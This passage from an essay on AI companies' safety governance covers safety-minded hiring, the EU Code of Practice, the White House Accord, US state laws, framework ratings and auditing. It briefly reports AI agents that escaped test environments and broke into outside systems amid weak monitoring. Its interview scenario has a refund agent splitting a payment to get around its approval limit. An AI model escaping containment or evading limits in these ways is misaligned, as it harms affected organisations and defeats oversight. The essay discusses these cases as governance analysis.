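Selecting for commitment to a mission can also select for agreement about strategy. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, and concludes that nobody should build more powerful models, is unlikely to apply to Anthropic or to sound committed if they do. This kind of hiring would then screen out the people most likely to question the race to build them. Coxon told Mills that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. A belief like that is hard for employees to challenge if they all had to share it to be hired.

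Hiring for commitment to safety can also help, because people who agree about the danger don't have to argue about whether to test for it and may find it easier to act together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. The sensible course is to ask candidates whether they care about harm, but not whether they share the company's plan for avoiding it. Interviewers could also ask candidates for the best argument against the plan and grade the quality of their answers.

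### An exercise and how to score it

The evidence favours structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a fixed scale. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed decades of research and found an average correlation with later job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, the highest of any method it covered, and 0.19 for unstructured ones. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 64% of the people who score in the top half of a structured interview turn out to be above-average performers, compared with 56% for an unstructured interview and 50% for picking at random.

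Most of those studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings. If supervisors don't notice when employees prevent harm, an interview can predict the ratings very well and still miss those employees. A company that wants to hire people with a safety mindset therefore has to test for it specifically.

One exercise would take about an hour. The candidate reads a short file on an AI agent that handles refunds for a shop and is due to launch tomorrow. The agent may refund up to $200 without approval, but an entry deep in the test log shows that it paid a $600 refund as three $200 refunds. The candidate has 20 minutes to write down how the agent could fail or be misused.

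An interviewer then plays the launch manager, who says that the log entry was a one-off and that a week's delay will cost the team its bonus. After the candidate answers, the interviewer presents new evidence that engineers have capped the total any customer can receive in a week and that 1,000 attempts to get around the cap have failed. The interview includes this last step because a company also needs people who can stop objecting when new evidence addresses their concern.

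| | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Lists only general risks | Spots the split refund | Also suggests other limits the agent might evade, and a test for them |
| Concern | Mentions only the shop's losses | Names others who could be hurt | Weighs how badly and how many |
| Readiness to object | Gives way to the manager, or ignores the new evidence | Objects, but sets no condition for launch | Says what must change first, and accepts good evidence that it has |

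Two interviewers should score separately before they compare notes, and should not just add up the points. A candidate with 5, 5 and 1 has the same total as one with 4, 3 and 4, but the first would see the danger and care about it but still let the launch go ahead. Requiring at least 3 in every row rules out the first candidate. The interviewers could finish by asking about a time when the candidate delayed something at work, what they lost by doing so and who could confirm it.

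Candidates can fake this too, but they would have to find the split refund first. The company would need many scenarios, because coaches would soon learn any single one. It should also try the exercise on its own staff first. If people who have found serious faults in real models score no better than their colleagues, the exercise isn't measuring the right skill.

After that, the company could keep the scores sealed for a year or two, then compare them with what its recruits found and whether their objections proved right. It would learn little about the people it turned away unless it also hired a few applicants with low scores, preferably into jobs where a missed fault is easy to fix.

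## What laws, voluntary commitments and outside ratings ask of AI companies

AI companies largely decide for themselves whom to hire, what their bonuses reward and how much compute to reserve for safety. Governments have begun to ask about these decisions, and outside researchers have begun to score what companies write about them. The most detailed requirements are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

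### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The code's safety chapter deals with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Commitment 8 covers responsibility, resources and culture.

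Under Measure 8.1, a company must define who is responsible for managing these risks at every level. It can choose its own structure, but it can presume that it complies if it adopts this one:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership of the risks | The executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products |
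| Assurance that the system works | A head of internal audit or similar, who reports to the board |

The code's structure is close to the compromise that seemed most sensible for OpenAI, in which safety researchers work inside the research division and someone outside the division checks it. In July 2026, OpenAI put research and safety under one vice-president. Under the code, she could own the risks, but someone with no responsibility for research would have to monitor them. OpenAI may have given that job to another executive, and it is free to defend a different arrangement.

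Under Measure 8.2, the people responsible for risk must get staff, money, information and compute "appropriate for the systemic risks". The code sets no minimum share of any of these and does not require the company to protect them. A manager can take compute back in a busy month as long as what remains is still appropriate, and a regulator who disagrees would have to show how much the work needed. The measure does not list time, which OpenAI's testers reportedly ran short of.

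Under Measure 8.3, a company must promote a healthy risk culture. The code gives seven examples of indicators:

- leaders who explain the company's safety policy to staff
- freedom to challenge decisions about risk
- incentives and independence for risk staff that discourage excessive risk-taking
- anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns
- internal reporting channels that people use and managers act on
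- a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy
- no retaliation, including through negative evaluations, against people who publish information about risks or give it to the authorities

These are only examples, so a company could cite a speech by its chief executive and an annual email without changing its bonus formula. The example about incentives covers the staff who assess and reduce risk but not the product managers and engineers whose promotions depend on launches, although the earlier cases suggest that their incentives matter at least as much.

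The example about retaliation also has a gap. Tomek Korbak said that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, a private evaluator. Even if his account is right, the example might not cover him, because talking to a private evaluator is not clearly the same as publishing information or giving it to the authorities.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has examined

By April 2026, 28 organisations had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list, but any company that offers general-purpose AI models in the EU without signing the code still has to comply with the AI Act in some other way.

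Signatories must keep records of how they carry out the code and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. They have to publish summaries of their safety policies and risk reports only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The regulator could therefore learn how many people and chips a safety team has, but the public probably won't.

The AI Office, which checks whether companies give their safety teams enough resources, needs staff to read those records. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They praised the unit's employees but said that there were few of them and that they "constantly have to meet urgent deadlines", which left nobody to study where the technology was heading.

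The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Its first known inquiry concerns the AI agents that escaped test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews reported the inquiry in mid-October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission asked both companies for more detail on the breaches and asked whether any organisation based in the EU had been affected. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

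The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have contested the act's reach for this reason. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

None of these reports mentions Commitment 8, but it could become relevant in an investigation into why the agents escaped, because two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests. An investigator could ask who received that warning, whether that person was also responsible for the launch date, and what resources the monitoring staff had.

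### The White House Accord

The main American commitment is the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House has since listed under SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor independently checks the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

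The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to these, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| By the end of | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor and announced a dated plan for technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls and aimed to have a board committee discuss compliance |

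The companies only have to "aim" for the board meeting, a word that also appears in the White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

The accord's commitments are voluntary, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, and there is no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

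Companies can also easily meet the December commitments in name only. The commitments don't specify a size, budget or reporting line for the internal team, so two people who report to the head of product would count. American hospitals likewise adopted the part of infection control that was easiest to count, the number of nurses. Still, the accord calls for concrete measures, including an internal check, an external check and a route to the board. Uber's self-driving unit, by comparison, had no safety division when its car killed Elaine Herzberg.

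### California, New York and Illinois

American states have gone further in making companies keep their own promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law also protects whistleblowers, which is its most direct effect on safety staff's incentives.

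New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires companies to publish frameworks. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028.

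None of the three laws appears to set a minimum for safety staff, money or compute, or to regulate what bonuses reward. Fining a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. For example, "we will allow testers appropriate time" is much harder to break than "we will give testers four weeks". Audits could reduce this problem if the auditors judge whether the controls work. If they only compare a company's conduct with its framework, a company with a vague framework will pass more easily.

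The EU could fine a company with yearly sales of $20 billion up to 3% of that, or $600 million. A $1 million fine in California, by contrast, would be less than many companies would lose by delaying a launch for a day.

### Scoring the frameworks

In a December 2025 assessment, the research organisation SaferAI scored what twelve companies promise in their frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, 50% that it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% that nobody could reasonably ask for more.

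Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%. On governance, which includes responsibility, audits and culture, it would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. This suggests that companies have not adopted better governance rules even though they know how to write them, since other industries have used risk officers and internal audits for decades. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk.

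Eight companies scored 10% or less for risk culture on SaferAI's scale, mostly because they had written little or nothing about it in their frameworks. Nvidia scored highest, with 75%, for making risk part of engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security. SaferAI counted only what was in the frameworks, so a company that gave every recruit a culture interview would get no credit for it unless it included the practice in its framework.

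Ratings can also be too high. SaferAI gave xAI 50% for risk culture, partly because xAI said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. But xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. SaferAI acknowledges that it may overrate companies that promise a lot and do little, and underrate those that do more than they write down.

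Ratings also depend on what the raters count. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers published research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third in its ratings. It discloses this and publishes its reasons for each score, so readers can check them. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which included commitments to pause unilaterally that Anthropic has since dropped.

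### How many people work on safety?

Companies rarely state in their safety frameworks how many people will carry them out. No leading AI company appears to publish figures for safety staff, spending and compute that outsiders could compare with a competitor's. The public figures come from different years and cover different things. The largest is Meta's. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security at Meta, and that the company had spent around $5 billion on this in the previous year. The 40,000 includes content moderators, many of whom work for contractors.

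| Company | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 25 people, 2023 | The Superalignment team |
| OpenAI | 1% to 2% of compute, 2023–24 | The same team, according to the New Yorker |
| Anthropic | More than 100 people, 2026 | Technical staff moving to alignment projects |
| Microsoft | 400 people, 2023 | Responsible AI, more than half of them full-time |
| Microsoft | Equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers | Its security programme |
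| Meta | About 40,000 people, 2024 | Safety and security, including content moderation |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show that Meta is 1,600 times as careful as OpenAI. Microsoft's figures for responsible AI and security differ by a factor of 85. Anthropic's figure is a change rather than a total, because it leaves out the people who already worked on alignment.

Even within one company, the share of staff who work on safety can vary several-fold depending on the definition. Suppose a company with 3,000 employees has 90 people researching how to align and control models, 120 testing models and building safeguards, 210 dealing with fraud and other misuse by customers, and 330 protecting its computers from attackers. It could truthfully say that 3%, 7%, 14% or 25% of its staff work on safety, depending on whether it counts the first group, the first two, the first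 three or all four. If safety work means finding, preventing or limiting harm from a product, the best answer is 14% plus the security staff who stop people from stealing models.

### A third of the research budget

The best-known proposed minimum is far higher than most of these shares. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Even the fifth of its compute that OpenAI promised but did not deliver was a smaller share.

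The proposal concerns research budgets, so most of Meta's moderators and Microsoft's security engineers would not count towards it. Headcount is a poor guide to whether a company meets the target, because compute can cost much more than salaries. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research staff and $5 billion on research compute. If a third of the researchers work on safety but get only 2% of the compute, the company spends about $433 million on safety, or 7% of the total.

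The company could raise its safety share without doing any more safety work. Developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests in the same stage, which makes the model both safer and easier to sell. If this stage costs $600 million and the company counts all of it as safety spending, the share rises from 7% to 17%. A legal minimum would encourage this kind of relabelling, just as bonuses for low injury rates encourage people not to report injuries.

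The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities, not an estimate of how much spending would make AI safe. Some companies might struggle to spend that much well, at least at first, because experienced safety researchers are scarce. But a number has an advantage over the EU's wording, "appropriate" resources, because a team can point to it when a manager refuses a request. A company could get much of that advantage by publishing its own minimum for compute and rules on which projects count, and letting an auditor check the usage records.

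### Can an outsider examine a culture?

Even a well-funded team can fail if nobody acts on its findings. *Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, draws on the sociologist Susan Silbey to argue that culture grows out of a company's history and who has power there, and can't be installed like an operating system. A policy or training course may therefore not have the effect its designers expect.

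Silicon Valley Bank is one of its examples. The risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money and the bank collapsed.

Appointing an official critic has a similar weakness. In experiments on group decisions, a devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew the dissent was only a role. Critics need information, independence and protection from retaliation, and the company has to agree beforehand which concerns will stop a project. Otherwise, people argue about that each time a concern comes up, usually with a deadline approaching.

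This is a good argument against treating the seven indicators in the EU code as a checklist, but outsiders may still be able to learn about a company's culture. Six months earlier, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had argued that auditors should examine culture along with a company's models and computing hardware. Staff interviews, for example, might reveal a habit of cutting corners, which would show auditors where to look for technical faults.

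One proposal sets out four levels of audit. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and includes interviews with key staff about reporting lines. The next takes months or longer. To compare the company's practice with its policy, auditors interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams, and read release checklists and records of how staff escalated concerns. They also see records of how the company allocated compute, which could have shown how much the Superalignment team got.

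Brundage and colleagues concede that audits at these two levels are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. The higher levels are meant to catch it but are not yet feasible. Employees may also be cautious with an auditor their employer pays, particularly after OpenAI's dismissals. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, has an interest in the idea because he now works at AVERI, which promotes these audits. But outsiders have examined safety cultures before, as the expert panel on Boeing did by interviewing staff.

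A safety review helps only if somebody acts on its findings. BP's Texas City refinery exploded months after consultants surveyed its staff about safety. The six companies that signed the White House Accord are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. The contracts will determine whether those auditors can see compute records, interview staff without a manager in the room and report directly to the board.
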